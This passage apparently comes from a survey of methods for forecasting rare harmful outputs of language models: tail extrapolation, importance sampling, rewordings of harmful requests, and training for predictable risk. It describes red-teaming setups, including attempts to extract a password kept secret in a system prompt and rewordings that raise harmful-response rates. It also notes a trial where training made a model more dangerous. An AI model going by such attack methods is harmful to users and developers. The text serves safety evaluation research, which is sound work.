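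| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: highest p | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: share of system prompts above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The paper reports that 72% of forecasts of the highest p were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must be off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. For 10,000 deployed queries, the average error fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000.

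Most results on dangerous information use the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a single pass through the model can compute. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled responses and counted those containing a key piece of information. Its average error for the highest p was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

In all these experiments, the test and deployed prompts came from the same generator, and the deployment was at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Forecasting for a billion prompts from a test of 1,000 would require extrapolating by a factor of a million, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale.

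### Why a forecast can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into parts, one of which is noise from the ten highest scores varying between samples. Even if the tail is exactly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example above, an error of that size would change the one-in-a-million forecast from 5% to about 2% or 11%.

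The noise also tends to make the forecasts too high. The method treats the highest of m test scores as the level that one prompt in m + 1 exceeds, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score usually lies further into the tail than that, so the line rises too steeply. This may be why only about a third of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

Curvature is a second source of error. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

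The most serious error for safety occurs when deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that the test set lacks. The line is then fitted only to other kinds of prompts, so the forecast can be far too low even if the line fits them well.

Forecasts can be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

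### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, q, under which failures are more common, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this. For a single prompt x, let h(y) be 1 if response y is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[h(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(y)\right] \approx \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x)}{q(y_j\mid x)}\,h(y_j)$$

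where the K responses on the right come from q. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure that the policy π can produce.

Suppose the failure probability p under π is 10⁻⁴. A sample of 500 responses from π will contain no failures about 95% of the time, and the standard error of the estimate is about 4.5 times p. Now suppose that q produces failures 20% of the time, and that each failure is 2,000 times as likely under q as under π. A sample of 500 responses from q will contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is still 10⁻⁴ on average, but its standard error is 9% of p.

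The gain depends on q producing the same failures as π. If half of p came from a kind of failure that q produces only once in a million responses, a sample of 500 would almost always miss it and give an estimate near 5 × 10⁻⁵. About one such sample in 2,000 would include it and give an estimate near 0.1. The estimates would be correct on average, but nearly all of them would be too low.

Angell and colleagues apply this to the 313 harmful requests described earlier. For q, they blend the tested model with a modified copy that gives harmful responses more often. Blending keeps the weights from varying too much. They choose the modification and the blend using a tenth of the requests. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

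This comparison leaves out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary responses contained no failures, so it can't check probabilities far below 10⁻⁴, though the paper reports estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². The method also needs access to the model's weights.

### From one query to new wordings

The same team had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure probability when another user words the same request differently.

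To predict the risk on new queries, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of queries exceed the threshold τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 63%. Estimates from the evaluation set closely matched the results on the deployment set at several thresholds.

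The test is easier than a real deployment. With 25 rewordings of each request and a random split, the chance that any given request is missing from the evaluation set is about one in 7,500. The deployment set therefore contained new wordings but almost certainly no new requests. It was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the prediction required little extrapolation. If developers estimate F by simple counting, the formula gives a probability of zero for any τ above the highest value in the evaluation set.

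### Rare prompts

Importance sampling can also search for rare prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies models that always choose the most likely next token, so only the prompt is random. The rare event is a model choosing a particular token. The paper samples from a distribution q that favours prompts that raise the model's score for that token.

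"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods on three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial prompt distributions. The target outputs had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the reference values came from 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to find most of the target outputs even once. Importance sampling was more accurate than two extrapolation methods, one using the model's internal activations and the other its output scores.

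This ranking depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's measure is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use a measure that stays finite, so the estimates need no adjustment. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events.

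Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It estimates the chance of reaching a first threshold, then the chance of reaching each higher threshold given the one before, and multiplies the results. Nine steps with a probability of 0.1 each give an estimate of 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. One of Wu and Hilton's activation methods did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer that bias.

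These experiments cover single tokens and prompts made of independently drawn tokens. Applying importance sampling to real users' prompts would require the probability of each prompt in deployment, which nobody knows. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the prompt distribution, but the estimate would be only as realistic as that model.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

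Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during testing. They keep the extrapolation method but train the model so that the extrapolation is more accurate. At each step, they randomly split a set of training prompts into a small fit set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the highest scores in the fit set and measure its error in predicting the highest scores in the deployment set. They train the model to reduce the squared error, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

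A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a trial with a fixed split and no safeguard against this, the highest failure probability on held-out prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any part of the gradient that would raise a prompt's risk score.

In the main language-model test, the system prompt for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, contains a password and an instruction never to reveal it. Users then try to extract the password. About 0.3% of the prompts are much stronger attacks than the rest. A fit set of 44 prompts contains none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 contains at least one about 94% of the time.

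On passwords held out of training, the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and the error itself by a factor of nearly 8. Training only to lower the risk, or correcting the forecasts without changing the model, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for a higher return.

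The password result is less useful than the factor of 60 suggests. Both the new method and direct risk reduction lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and accurately forecasting such a tiny probability has little practical value. In a later version of the password test, much of the gain also came from narrowing the spread of the scores. When the scores were rescaled to their original spread, the squared error was about five times as large as before training.

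A gentler version of the method limits changes to both the risk scores and their spread. It reduced squared error by a factor of 4.4 on passwords and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Most of this gain remained after rescaling. This is better evidence that training can straighten a tail, though the improvement is modest.

The risk score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could score well and still leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

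The method needs a deployment-sized set of scores for each training set, and the held-out sets contained the same kinds of prompts as the training sets. It can therefore make forecasts from small new test sets more accurate, but it can't prepare the model for kinds of prompts missing from training.

### Forecasts and guarantees

All these methods assume that the test prompts resemble those seen in deployment. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. Extrapolation also requires the test set to reach the part of the tail where the fitted law holds. Importance sampling doesn't need such a law, but its proposal distribution q must produce every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample.

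The risk score must also cover the whole failure. The probability of one harmful sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge errors discussed earlier either, so a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ keeps the estimate near 10⁻⁴ even if the true value is 10⁻⁹.

A distribution-free bound needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it still requires test prompts from the deployed distribution and a correct score. Suppose developers use the highest of m test scores as an upper limit on the score that one prompt in n exceeds. This limit holds with probability

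$$1-\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^m$$

For 95% confidence, m must be about 3n. A limit for the worst prompt in a million therefore takes about three million test prompts, and 1,000 prompts give only 0.1% confidence. The ε/a margin for CVaR is equally uninformative. With 1,000 prompts and a = 10⁻⁶, it is about 43,000, although the loss can't exceed 1.

The bound is vacuous because it has to allow for cases that the forecast rules out by assumption. Suppose that one prompt in a million always produces a harmful response, and that the other prompts follow the line in the earlier example. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss the dangerous one. The forecast will still be about 5%, although the true probability for that prompt is 100%. A 95% interval around the fitted line would not fix this, because its coverage would be 95% only if the line continued beyond the data.

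Forecasts can still help developers decide where to look for failures. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. They chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.
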